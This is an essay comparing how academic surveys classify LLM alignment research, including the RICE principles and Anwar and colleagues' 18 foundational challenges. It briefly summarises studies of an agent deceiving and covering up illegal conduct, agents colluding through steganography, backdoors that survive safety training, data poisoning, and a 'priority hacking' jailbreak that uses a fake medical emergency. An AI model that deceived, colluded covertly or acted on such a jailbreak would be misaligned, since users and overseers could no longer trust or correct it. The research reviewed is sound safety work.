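Razeghi adds that a common type of test may not reveal those priorities. Many preference datasets pair each prompt with two ready-made answers. For the order about the syrup, these might be a lie and a flat refusal. In use, the chatbot might instead ask a pharmacist to confirm the order, or tell the customer about the recall. The test wouldn't show how often it did either. Razeghi bounds the error using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the ready-made answers and the model's own answers have similar distributions, the test must be a good guide to the model's behaviour. If the distributions differ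 greatly, the test could be badly wrong.

In Ji and colleagues' scheme, the alignment requirements can settle such conflicts. The pharmacy could require its chatbot to refuse orders to misstate a product's safety, but also require it never to resist being switched off. The pharmacy would still have to make that choice itself, because RICE gives it no reason to rank one principle above the other.

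### Where alignment ends

The RICE principles include ethicality, so alignment in this sense is broader than intent alignment. A chatbot that lied about the syrup on its developer's orders would be doing what the developer intended, but it would fail the ethicality principle.

Ji and colleagues defend the broader definition by arguing that wanting a system to carry out a task is a value-neutral preference, and that systems should also be aligned with moral considerations. They add that human values matter in every part of alignment, citing research on values in all four pillars. This second argument is partly circular, since they chose what the pillars include.

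Their table supports them better. Seven of the 17 rows have ethicality as a primary objective, but only three have it as the sole one: evaluations of social concerns, work on teaching and testing moral values, and game theory for cooperative AI. The other four, including RLHF and red teaming, also have another primary objective. Someone who preferred a stricter definition, such as intent alignment, could therefore drop three rows rather than seven and keep most of the survey.

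Ji and colleagues changed how they treat malicious use between versions of the survey. In an early version, they discussed it under the heading "AI Safety beyond Alignment" and said that it should not count as an alignment failure. In a later version, they said only that it might not count, and retitled the discussion to refer to the boundaries of alignment. They added that a system that helps a criminal is aligned with a person who has bad intentions but not with universally held values. This position fits better with ethicality as a principle. It also means that describing a system as "aligned" is not very informative without specifying with whom or what.

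Methods that aim at ethicality may also fail to achieve it. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) questions the common assumption that people's preferences are concrete expressions of their values, so that aligning a system with their preferences also aligns it with their values. Ji and colleagues list ethicality as a primary objective of RLHF, even though RLHF learns from preferences. If the pharmacists preferred short answers because they had hundreds to read, training would make the chatbot brief without making it more ethical. The filled circle is best read as showing what researchers hope RLHF will do.

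### Later uses of RICE

RICE has spread beyond academic surveys. IBM's *What is AI alignment?*, an explainer for general readers, presents the four as key principles that researchers have identified. They are one survey's way of summarising the field's aims, but IBM's wording makes them sound like an established finding.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) includes RICE among several sets of principles that researchers have proposed as measurements of alignment, and credits FATE with adding an emphasis on fairness and accountability. FATE does add accountability, but ethicality in RICE already covers bias against particular groups. "Measurements" is also too strong a word, because the principles don't include a scale or a test. Developers have to supply those in the alignment requirements.

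Malomgré and Simoens use RICE more like a checklist for their proposal to keep a reward model separate from the systems that use it. They assign robustness and interpretability to the reward model, and controllability and ethicality to the process by which experts audit and correct it. They conclude that the model and the process together satisfy the "technical" RICE principles and so support FATE's goals for society. Ji and colleagues drew a similar division between technical and social lists, though "technical" fits ethicality poorly because ethicality depends on what a society values.

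A checklist like this can show that a design has a component intended for each principle, but not that the components work. The first version of the pharmacy's chatbot could have passed one even though it recommended adult doses for children. Its developers might have cited misspelt questions in the training data for robustness, the reasons given with each answer for interpretability, an off switch for controllability and the pharmacists' ratings for ethicality.

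## How does the 2024 survey of foundational challenges divide the field?

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar and colleagues, classifies unsolved problems, whereas Ji and colleagues classify existing research. The survey appeared online in April 2024 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, that September. It groups 18 challenges into three categories: scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical challenges, which concern the technology together with the people and institutions that build, use and regulate it.

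Krueger and Anwar (2024) announced the survey as a comprehensive research agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. They had in mind a typical reader who was a first-year doctoral student new to the subject. Anwar, who led the project, was a second-year doctoral student. The team also wanted to address academics' worry that useful machine learning research now takes resources that only companies have, so they had a reason to favour problems that a university researcher could take on.

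The agenda also serves as a survey because it reviews related work, which contributes to its length of about 100 pages of main text. The journal doesn't strictly separate agendas and surveys either. In 2025 it gave its Survey Certification to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, although that title also refers to open problems.

### Alignment, safety and assurance

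Anwar and colleagues define safety separately from alignment, which they use to mean alignment with the developer's intentions. They call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Safety depends on how people use the system as well as how it works, so an aligned model that lacks medical skill would still be unsafe in a clinic. The definition leaves out intentional harm and doesn't specify what counts as a harm.

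A system can also be safe but useless. In a comment on the forum announcement, the researcher who introduced the phrase "safety-performance trade-offs" recalled using a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety.

The 2024 survey defines assurance broadly, to include scientific understanding, tests of behaviour, explanations of a model's behaviour or inner workings, and responsible practice by the developer. Ji and colleagues treat assurance as one of four pillars, but in the 2024 survey it is the purpose of the whole scheme. The survey's three categories loosely follow these kinds of evidence. Understanding belongs to the first category, tests and explanations to the second, and developers' practices mostly to the third.

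### The 18 challenges

Anwar and colleagues number their research questions from 1 to 214. The last column gives the number under each challenge.

| Category | Challenge | What is unsolved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | In-context learning | How a model learns a new task from its prompt | 8 |
| Scientific understanding | Capabilities | What it means for a model to have an ability, and how to detect one | 14 |
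| Scientific understanding | Effects of scale | Which abilities appear as models grow | 18 |
| Scientific understanding | Reasoning | How models reason, and what limits them | 7 |
| Scientific understanding | Agents | What can go wrong when a model plans and acts by itself | 6 |
| Scientific understanding | Multi-agent safety | Whether systems that are safe alone are safe together | 9 |
| Scientific understanding | Safety-performance trade-offs | How much usefulness safety costs | 6 |
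| Development and deployment methods | Pretraining | How to stop harmful text from producing a misaligned model | 8 |
| Development and deployment methods | Finetuning | How to change a model deeply, not just superficially | 8 |
| Development and deployment methods | Evaluation | How to get test results that people can trust | 13 |
| Development and deployment methods | Interpretability | How to explain a model's behaviour faithfully | 17 |
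| Development and deployment methods | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | How to stop hostile text from overriding safeguards and instructions | 11 |
| Development and deployment methods | Poisoning and backdoors | How to find and remove faults that attackers plant through training data | 6 |
| Sociotechnical challenges | Values | Whose values a model should follow, and what to do when values conflict | 13 |
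| Sociotechnical challenges | Malicious use | How to limit disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons | 14 |
| Sociotechnical challenges | Trustworthiness | How to protect users from bias, unreliable answers and over-reliance | 7 |
| Sociotechnical challenges | Socioeconomic effects | How to manage the effects on work, inequality and education | 15 |
| Sociotechnical challenges | Governance | Which rules and institutions could work | 34 |

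The survey groups problems roughly by the kind of work they require. Some need an explanation, some need a better technique, and some need the expertise of economists, lawyers or philosophers more than that of computer scientists.

### Scientific understanding: can a prompt make a model do anything?

The first category covers how language models work and how researchers could predict their behavior. Engineers rely partly on physics to show that bridges and nuclear reactors are safe, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that testing alone can show that a language model is safe. They mostly look for qualitative understanding, because general insights may outlast any particular model.

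The survey's first challenge is in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few customer reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a language model can label the next one without being retrained. This is convenient, but a prompt might also teach a model something dangerous or get round its safeguards.

Researchers have two main explanations for how a model learns from examples in its prompt. One is that the model matches the prompt to patterns from its pretraining. The other is that pretraining has produced a learning algorithm inside the model, which then runs on the examples. Bai and colleagues showed in 2023 that the second is possible for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They proved that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, on a small two-layer network. Their proof doesn't establish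 that real language models do this. Even for linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to data, researchers disagree about which algorithm a transformer uses.

A related problem is how much a prompt can change a model's behaviour. A fixed model is a universal approximator in context if, for any continuous function and any margin of error, there is a prompt that keeps the model's output within that margin of the function's value for every input in a given range. If chatbots had this property, some prompt could draw out almost any behaviour, and no amount of finetuning could rule out jailbreaks.

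Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can have the property, but their construction stores every possible function in the model, which makes the model unrealistically large. In 2024 Petrov and colleagues showed that a relatively small model can have the property without memorising anything. Their construction still needs hand-made weights and extremely long prompts, so it is weak evidence about models that developers train in the ordinary way. This leads to question 5: which network designs have the property, and how does pretraining affect it? The project website lists only seven questions on in-context learning and omits this one, so the question was probably added late.

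### Methods: are larger models easier to poison?

The second category asks whether existing techniques are good enough to rely on. It covers training, then evaluation and interpretability, then security.

One of the two security challenges is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison large image models for about $60 by editing public web pages that developers use as training data. Anwar and colleagues thought a similar attack on the pretraining of language models was likely to work, but nobody had yet demonstrated one. Cost was a major obstacle, since they estimated that pretraining even the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $300,000.

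Researchers had therefore studied poisoning mainly in the later stages of training, and their results conflicted on how model size affects vulnerability. Wan and colleagues poisoned the data used to teach models to follow instructions. They found that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks on a single task but less vulnerable to attacks meant to install a universal backdoor, which would unlock harmful behaviour of any kind. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human feedback in RLHF and found no substantial difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

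There was also indirect evidence that larger models might be more vulnerable to attacks through their training data. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When asked to play Pangolin, the model replied in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Larger models are better at this kind of inference, so an attacker might be able to change how one behaves just by publishing a description of the desired behavior. Hubinger and colleagues found that ordinary safety finetuning usually fails to remove a backdoor, and that backdoors survive it better in larger models.

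These results lead to Question 128, which is how scale affects a model's vulnerability at each stage of training, and whether the effect differs between narrow and general attacks. Question 126 is whether some form of finetuning could replace pretraining in such experiments to reduce their cost.

### Sociotechnical challenges: what happens to jobs?

Challenges in the third category mainly need expertise from outside AI and require researchers to consider a model as part of a society. Anwar and colleagues name the relevant fields for each challenge, including economics, political science and sociology for socioeconomic effects. They also accept different kinds of evidence here, such as qualitative studies and research that affected communities help to lead.

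New technology has displaced workers since the Industrial Revolution, but most of them eventually found other work as the economy grew. The survey gives three reasons why language models might break this pattern. First, jobs may change faster than people can retrain. Second, a growing share of income may go to the owners of machines, so that wages fall while the economy grows. The survey notes that the median male blue-collar worker in the United States earns less, after inflation, than his counterpart did four decades ago, although the economy has tripled in size. Third, if machines could do almost all work, wages would fall to the cost of running the machines.

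Developers and employers have some influence over whether a model assists workers or replaces them. A model that suggests replies to a call-centre worker makes that worker more productive, while one that takes the calls replaces the worker. Question 166 in the survey is how to forecast the effects on the number and quality of jobs in each sector, and how to help people move to new work.

Under intent alignment, a model that replaces a call centre exactly as its developer wanted is perfectly aligned. The survey still includes job losses because its definition of safety covers harm even if nobody planned it. Question 176 links job losses to safety more directly, because automation could leave skilled workers with less power to object to uses of AI they consider immoral, as some technology workers did when they protested against Project Maven, a US military AI project.

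### The rule for choosing challenges

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if it would be very hard to assure the safety and alignment of language models without overcoming it. They prioritized challenges that were unambiguous (meaning not speculative), ready for research, and highly relevant to the risks of current or forthcoming models.

This excluded the more speculative dangers of advanced AI, for which the survey directs readers to other work, including a 2020 agenda on AI and human survival that Krueger co-wrote. The focus on language models excluded more, such as research on agent foundations, provably safe systems, recommender systems, robots and image generators.

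The distinction between speculative and unambiguous seems to depend on whether someone has run an experiment. Deception by an AI agent might have sounded speculative a few years earlier, but the survey could cite Scheurer and colleagues, who found that an agent built on GPT-4 kept deceiving people after being told that its conduct was illegal, and tried to cover it up. It could also cite Motwani and colleagues, who found that AI agents could collude through steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, even when instructed not to.

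A rule like this suits doctoral students, who need something to experiment on. It also keeps dangers specific to much more capable systems off the list until such systems are close, which is a drawback if those dangers would take many years to prevent.

Anwar and colleagues did not always apply the rule strictly. They name cooperative AI among the subjects they left out, yet several of their questions on multi-agent safety are about cooperation. In question 62, for instance, they ask how to adapt methods such as contracts and reputation systems to agents built on language models.

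### Where the categories overlap

Evaluation appears in both technical categories. Under scientific understanding, the difficulty is interpreting test results. Anwar and colleagues want researchers to be able to show whether an ability is absent from a model, partly present, or robustly present. They suggest writing f|_A ≈ g to mean that model f behaves like the ideal function g on every input in a set A. For example, a model might add correctly for all numbers below 1,000, but the claim would not cover larger numbers. They also suggest looking for the part of the network that does the adding, or borrowing factor analysis from psychology to infer a few underlying abilities from the scores of many models.

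The difficulty under methods is that the tests are faulty. Small changes in wording can change a score, and a model may have seen the answers in training. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on popular programming and mathematics problems than on obscure ones, but only for problems published before its training data ended.

That distinction is reasonable, but some research falls on both sides of it. Safety finetuning can suppress an ability without removing it, so a model may fail a test of something it can do. The survey discusses this under capabilities, as a reason not to infer from a failed test that the ability is absent. It discusses a similar problem under evaluation, where the concern is that training models to behave well in familiar tests makes their remaining faults harder to find. A paper on how to uncover suppressed abilities could fit under either heading.

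Agents fit less well into a single category. Anwar and colleagues put them under scientific understanding because they wanted researchers to understand the risks before agents became common. But many of the questions there are about building things, including better monitoring systems (question 51), "watchdog" agents that detect collusion (question 60) and training that prevents it (question 61). The other two categories also include questions about agents, with attacks that take control of them under jailbreaks (question 125) and legal frameworks for them under governance (question 201).

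The survey's definitions fit two of the sociotechnical challenges poorly, though they fit the 13 technical challenges much better. The definition of safety excludes intentional harm, yet the survey includes 14 questions on malicious use. For the challenge on values, Anwar and colleagues explicitly drop their assumption that the developer's intentions are the ones that matter, and ask whose values a model should follow.

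### What the authors concede

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that 13 of their 18 challenges are fully technical. They add that they favoured the parts of the sociotechnical challenges that research could address, and that their discussion of governance leans towards the United States, Europe and China.

Counting challenges somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. Sociotechnical challenges make up 28% of the list but have 83 of the 214 questions, or 39%. Governance alone has 34, nearly twice as many as any other challenge. Governance covers data, computing power, corporate influence and international cooperation, any of which could have been a separate challenge. In-context learning, a single ability of language models, is a separate challenge with eight questions.

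The survey also concedes that a separate sociotechnical category oversimplifies, because social and technical problems affect each other. It keeps the category for modularity, so that readers from many disciplines can find what they need and read the challenges in any order. Another reason is that technical researchers might otherwise ignore social problems as messy or out of scope.

"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" describes the alternative of spreading social issues through the whole document instead of giving them a separate category, and to some extent it already does this. The pretraining section includes the finding that filters meant to remove harmful text also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups. The evaluation section includes the point that researchers test models mostly in English, although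 GPT-4 behaved unsafely more often in languages with little training data. The third category, on sociotechnical challenges, also contains technical work, such as question 210, on how to verify what data a developer used to train a model. The separate category is probably still worth having, since an economist is unlikely to search a chapter on pretraining for problems to work on, but it is a poor guide to how much of alignment research is social.

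### How the challenges have aged

Anwar and colleagues expected their list to become outdated. They predicted that ordinary progress in language models would solve or sidestep some challenges, change the form of others and make others more urgent. The three categories are broad enough to cover the research of 2025 and 2026, but some of that research now fits more than one category.

Reasoning has changed the most since the survey appeared. The survey's question 45 is whether training on reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions, robustly improves a model's reasoning, and how well any improvement extends to unfamiliar problems. Leading developers have since made training for step-by-step reasoning routine, and it clearly helps. The survey had already reported a theoretical reason why it might. In a single pass, a transformer can't solve some fairly simple problems, such as determining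 whether a path connects two points in a network. If it can write out enough intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But a transformer may be unable to learn a solution that it can represent.

Researchers know less about why the training works. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the interaction between reinforcement learning and pretrained models as not fully understood. It also treats it as an open question whether robust alignment is mathematically possible, which is close to the concern behind question 5. Both are theoretical problems, but the 2024 scheme puts the effect of finetuning on a pretrained model under methods, so someone looking for theory could easily miss it.

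Interpretability and unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) now each have a separate literature on open problems. Sharkey and 28 colleagues wrote about those in interpretability in 2025. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* appeared the same year and is cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the 2024 survey, unlearning was only part of the finetuning challenge, which included two questions about targeted changes to a model. Both subjects still fit under methods, but unlearning and every other kind of finetuning are now rather a lot to put under one heading.

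Agents matter far more now than when Anwar and colleagues wrote the survey. People then used language models chiefly for search and chat, and the survey gave agents six questions, tied for the fewest. One of these, question 50, is how to measure an agent's tendency to deceive people, seek power or preserve itself. Measurement is still in dispute, as the title of *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) shows. A new edition of the survey would probably have to consider agents under nearly every challenge, because a jailbreak or a hidden backdoor can do more damage in a system that acts by itself.

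Research on conflicts between values has moved towards computer science. The 2024 survey assigned the challenge on values to philosophy, law, sociology and six other fields, none of them machine learning. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts in the model itself by representing its preferences as a graph. Each point is an instruction or a value, and each connection shows which of the two it joins takes priority in a given context. They infer these priorities from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

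They found that the graph changes over time and may not be consistent across contexts. This complicates one solution that Anwar and colleagues mentioned, giving a model an explicit ranking of its principles, because the model may not apply the ranking in the same way everywhere.

The shifting priorities also create a weakness that Tang and colleagues call priority hacking, in which an attacker invents a context where some other value outranks safety. Someone might claim, for example, that a child has swallowed an unknown chemical and that only the full recipe will save her. In the 2024 scheme, a technical defence against priority hacking would belong under jailbreaks, but deciding what the model should do if the story were true would belong under values. Tang and colleagues regard many ethical dilemmas as philosophically irreducible, so better engineering may block the attack without settling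 how the model should respond to a real emergency.

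## What other divisions do academic surveys use?

Ji and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues each combine several ways of dividing research. Most other surveys rely mainly on one. Some divide research by the source of an alignment failure, some by the stage of a model's lifecycle at which the work takes place, and some by what the model is supposed to be like. At least one divides it by whether the model or its users should adapt. Each of these divisions makes some research easy to find but leaves other research without a heading.

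### Where the failure comes from

Shen and colleagues at Tianjin University divided the field by the source of the failure. In their survey, which they put online in September 2023, they complained that existing reviews of language model alignment dealt mostly with outer alignment (setting the right objective) and often ignored inner alignment (getting the model to adopt that objective). They wanted to include the neglected research, even thought experiments that nobody had yet tried on a language model.

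"Large Language Model Alignment: A Survey" was written partly to bring alignment researchers together with researchers who work on making language models more capable, and its headings suit that aim. Its division into outer alignment, inner alignment and interpretability comes from alignment researchers such as Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo and Victoria Krakovna, and it cites the Alignment Forum for several definitions. Under those headings it places work that language model researchers already knew, including many variants of RLHF.

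Within outer alignment, the survey divides methods on a different basis, how far human supervision can reach. In what it calls non-recursive oversight, people judge the model's answers directly, so the method stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. RLHF is the main example. Scalable oversight gives people help, for instance by breaking a task into pieces small enough to check.

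The survey's dividing principle, where alignment can fail, accounts for only two of its five main categories, outer and inner alignment. The other three are mechanistic interpretability, attacks and evaluation. Mechanistic interpretability is a tool for working out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Shen and colleagues concede that it isn't aimed directly at alignment, though it can help with both the outer and the inner kind. The chapter on attacks covers privacy leaks, backdoors and adversarial inputs, and the chapter on evaluation covers tests of factual accuracy, ethics, toxicity and bias.

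Shen and colleagues' survey has about a third as many pages on inner alignment as on outer alignment, although it was partly meant to correct that imbalance. There were few experiments on inner alignment to report. A separate heading is still useful for research at such an early stage. It covers types of failure, possible methods and proposed experiments, so newcomers can see that the problem exists and how little had been tested.

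Shen and colleagues' reasons to worry about language models include carbon emissions and an estimate that the models will affect about 80% of the US workforce. But their taxonomy has no place for research on what governments should do about either problem, because neither lies in a model's objective.

### Stages of the pipeline

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) divided the research by stages of the pipeline, the sequence of steps by which developers turn data into a working model. Their headings were data collection, training, and evaluation. Each corresponds to a practical difficulty: good training examples are expensive, reinforcement learning is often unstable, and standard benchmarks miss much of what a model can do.

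The best argument for this survey's scheme, which was developed at Huawei, is its section on data, a subject with no obvious place in the division into outer and inner alignment. The section covers data written by people, such as the 15,000 prompts and answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand, under instructions not to use the web or other AI systems. It also covers a cheaper method called Self-Instruct, in which a language model reads a few tasks from a pool and writes new ones. A filter removes the poor ones, the model answers the rest, and the results go back into the pool for the next round.

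Text from a model can be repetitive. One team that asked ChatGPT for jokes got only 25 distinct patterns in thousands of samples. Developers who need data in other languages can translate a question before the model answers it, which may preserve cultural patterns but often produces a weaker answer. Or they can have the model answer in English and translate the result, which improves the answer but loses those patterns.

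The Huawei survey uses "alignment" very loosely. Its section on data includes phi-1, a small model whose developers used textbook-like exercises to improve its reasoning and programming. This work would hardly count as alignment research under a definition based on values, and it's doubtful even under one based on intentions. Sorting by stage doesn't separate data that makes a model more capable from data that makes it safer, because both enter the pipeline at the same point.

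*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the pipeline to a model's whole life, from preparing data through pretraining and post-training to deployment and commercial use. A separate chapter covers editing or removing some of a model's knowledge. The survey's comparison with 25 earlier surveys on language models and agents shows that 19 of them cover deployment and 17 cover finetuning, but only six cover pretraining.

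Alignment has a much smaller role in the full-stack survey, which is about safety as a whole, than in the survey by Ji and colleagues. The full-stack survey counts alignment as one step towards safety. It divides post-training into finetuning, which is meant to improve performance, and alignment, which is meant to fit the model to human preferences.

The longer pipeline works well for classifying attacks. Anwar and colleagues treat data poisoning as a single challenge, whereas the full-stack survey discusses the safety of pretraining data, finetuning data and alignment data separately, so a developer can see what to check before each stage. Under pretraining, for example, the survey cites evidence that poisoning as little as 0.1% of the data can have effects that survive extensive finetuning. Someone who studies backdoors in general, however, has to consult several sections.

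*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts roughly where the Huawei scheme ends. It reviews ways to change a finished model's behaviour with little or no retraining, and groups them by whether they intervene before, during or after decoding, the process in which a model generates its answer piece by piece.

Before decoding, developers can change the prompt. In one study, a single set of standing instructions and three worked examples brought an untuned model's performance close to that of finetuned models. During decoding, developers can alter the probabilities of possible next words. One method measures how these probabilities differ between two small models and applies the difference to the probabilities of a much larger model. After decoding, developers can filter the answer or have it rewritten.

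Readers can also use this order to see which methods are available to them. Anyone can rewrite a prompt, even for a commercial model that only its owner can inspect, but many methods that act during decoding need access to the model's internal workings. The survey by Ji and colleagues defines forward alignment as training, so prompting and decoding methods have no obvious place in its categories, although they plainly change how a system behaves.

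The stages also depend on whose pipeline a survey describes. In *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) took the perspective of a company adopting a model built by someone else. They drew alignment methods from existing surveys, including those of Ji, Shen and the Huawei team, rather than searching for new papers. They then reclassified the methods by phase of adoption and by a distinction from economics.

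Before the company chooses a model, it faces the problem of hidden characteristics, like a buyer who can't judge a used car. It can test the model itself or rely on information the developer publishes. After deployment, the problem is hidden actions, and the company has to monitor what the model does. A pharmacy chain choosing a chatbot would do its evaluation near the beginning, whereas the Huawei scheme puts evaluation last.

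Faults that arise at one stage and appear at another are hard to classify under any of these schemes. Goal misgeneralisation, for example, begins in training but may show up only in use, after the model has passed its evaluation. A paper on the subject could go under any of the three stages, so readers interested in hidden goals would have to look under all of them.

### Properties and targets

Surveys can also classify research by the properties a good model would have, rather than by the alignment process. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose seven properties in *Trustworthy LLMs*: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. They divided these into 29 subcategories and designed tests for eight, which they ran on several widely used models. Models with more alignment training generally did better, but the benefit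 varied between categories.

That result shows the main strength of sorting by property, which is that each heading can become a test. A single score would have hidden the variation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026) summarizes the survey as a framework of risks. The categories needed little change, because most of the subcategories are already failings, such as hallucination and stereotype bias.

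Some placements are debatable. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, comes under reliability, and toxicity comes under social norms instead of safety. More seriously, none of the seven properties corresponds to controllability, one of the four RICE principles, so a model could do well on all 29 subcategories and still resist correction. Research on shutting systems down, or on supervising work that people can't judge, barely appears in this scheme.

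*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) instead sorts research into three levels, by whether it tries to align a model with instructions, preferences or values. For example, a pharmacy chatbot reaches the first level if it answers a dosage question correctly, the second if the answer is also clear and courteous, and the third if it follows principles about what is good or bad, such as not harming customers.

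Yao and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia rank values highest, partly because preferences have weaknesses. A limited set of choices between answers may not be enough to infer a general rule, and people contradict themselves and one another. As a result, a model may treat similar questions differently. They argue that explicit principles could make alignment more efficient and stable.

The boundary between the top two levels is less clear than the ranking suggests. Yao and colleagues use "preferences" for what people show implicitly and "values" for principles that somebody has stated. A target's level therefore seems to depend as much on its form as on its content, and a wish for polite answers could apparently move up a level once someone wrote it down.

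Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use a finer list of six targets, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. They add a person's intentions, the desires the person would have if rational and informed, and the person's interests. These additions distinguish cases that the three levels treat as the same. For example, customers may prefer a medicine that harms them, so a chatbot that served their preferences would fail to serve their interests. Like Yao and colleagues, Shen, Knearem and colleagues choose values as the best available target.

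Sorting by target suits research on whose values a model should learn and how to express them, but it is much less informative about methods. RLHF can teach a model to be concise or to follow moral principles, and scalable oversight could help with both goals, so a reader interested in either method has to look under several targets.

### Which side adapts

The schemes above all focus mostly on changing the model. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (Hua Shen, not the Tianhao Shen of the Tianjin survey) also cover how people adapt to AI. Under "aligning AI to humans", they ask which values researchers study, how people specify them, and how developers can build them into systems. Under "aligning humans to AI", they ask how people learn to understand and criticise AI, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response to it.

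They argue that research in one direction misses what happens once people start using a system. In one study they cite, explanations that AI researchers had considered effective did not help people find a system's errors. In another, an AI writing assistant changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, which created new requirements for the next assistant.

Their method was unusually explicit for an alignment survey. They began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 and kept 411. Thirteen researchers from several disciplines then recorded what each paper covered, which allowed them to report gaps as well. For example, they listed 69 human values and found no papers on loyalty or protecting the environment. Most studies of people working with AI assumed that the AI was the less capable partner.

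These are gaps in computing research. Shen, Knearem and colleagues acknowledge that they drew mainly on machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction, and that psychology and other fields also study alignment. Loyalty to or from a machine might look less neglected in a survey that included those fields.

Human-computer interaction benefits most from this scheme. Researchers who train language models usually ask people for ratings or rankings, while those who design interfaces also learn from sketches, gestures and location data. Developers who compare the two can see several kinds of feedback they could be using.

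The bidirectional scheme also classifies governance differently from Ji and colleagues, who put regulation and audits in backward alignment. There, regulation is part of society's reaction to AI, and auditing is part of how people learn to think critically about it. The bidirectional scheme therefore places both under aligning humans to AI, although a regulator may well be trying to change the AI.

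Whether the second direction counts as alignment depends on the definition. A course that teaches pharmacists when to distrust a chatbot makes accidents less likely but doesn't change the chatbot, so it would not improve intent alignment. It fits better under safety as Anwar and colleagues define it, which depends partly on how people use a system. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 version of the work for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, addresses this by recommending that researchers define alignment explicitly and treat it as a relationship that changes over time.

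The bidirectional scheme leaves out most research on what happens inside models, because Shen, Knearem and colleagues chose to analyse what models produce rather than their internal representations. Yet they suggest that judging an AI system's honesty may require mechanistic interpretability, a field their taxonomy excludes.

### Which principle prevails in 2025 and 2026?

Surveys now most often divide research on language model alignment by pipeline, though recent ones often apply this division to just one part of a model's development. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes earlier reviews as organised mainly around algorithms or pipelines. It compares itself with five surveys from 2023 to 2025 on human feedback, preference learning, optimisation algorithms, reward design and the scaling of post-training. None takes risks, properties or institutions as its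 main perspective.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) is typical. It divides work on rewards into feedback, reward design and optimisation, and compares these to diagnosis, prescription and treatment in medicine. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, observes that much of the literature is organised by the objective that an algorithm optimises. He proposes a pipeline for the data instead, and writes the data set as

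D = {(x, y, s) : x ~ P(x), y ~ S(y | x), s ~ E(s | x, y)}.

Here x is a prompt from a distribution of tasks P, y is a set of candidate answers produced by a strategy S, and s is an evaluator E's judgement of those answers. For the pharmacy, x could be a question about cough syrup, y two answers from the chatbot, and s a pharmacist's choice between them.

Song's three stages cover the choices that developers make. In response synthesis, they decide how to produce answers, and in preference evaluation, they decide who or what will judge those answers. In preference instantiation, they turn the judgements into scores, comparisons or rankings that a training algorithm can use.

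A mistake at an early stage limits every later stage. If neither answer asks about the customer's age, the pharmacist can't favour one that does, whichever algorithm the developers use next. A survey arranged by algorithm would make such a mistake easy to overlook.

*Complex Feedback* divides research mainly by the form of the feedback. People can compare answers, score them, or write comments and corrections. In one data set, its authors found that simple comparisons already contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, while scores and comments added little. This is partly to be expected, because the goal was to recover a preference. The authors stress that comments are more useful for other purposes, such as finding where a chain of reasoning went wrong. The paper divides methods in a more familiar way, by whether they use a reward model.

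These three surveys would fall mostly within one pillar of Ji and colleagues' scheme, learning from feedback. The Tianjin team's 2023 complaint still applies to them, since they concentrate on giving a model the right training signal. Other surveys cover other parts of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), for example, covers only interpretability and sorts techniques by function, such as finding features or intervening to change behaviour.

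That separation can cause even readers who only care about feedback to miss relevant work. Naseem reports evidence that RLHF mainly changes the parts of a model that affect how it begins and phrases its answers, and leaves its core knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged. This evidence is directly relevant to how deeply such training changes a model, but a survey of training methods may not cover the literature it comes from.

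Some recent surveys divide the research in other ways. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) sorts work by the diversity of people's preferences, by alignment priority and by change over time. This gives conflicts between people a prominence they lack in surveys organized by the training pipeline. But the survey concentrates on post-training and does not try to cover pretraining, interpretability or governance in full.

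Dividing research by pipeline stage is probably the most common approach because it is easy to apply. Many new papers propose a change to some step of training, and the abstract usually makes clear which step. Other divisions can be harder to apply, since it may be debatable whether a failure is outer or inner, and a single method may serve several properties. The full-stack survey shows that pipeline stages can support a very broad taxonomy, but most recent surveys that use them are narrower.

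The table includes the surveys by Ji and Anwar for comparison.

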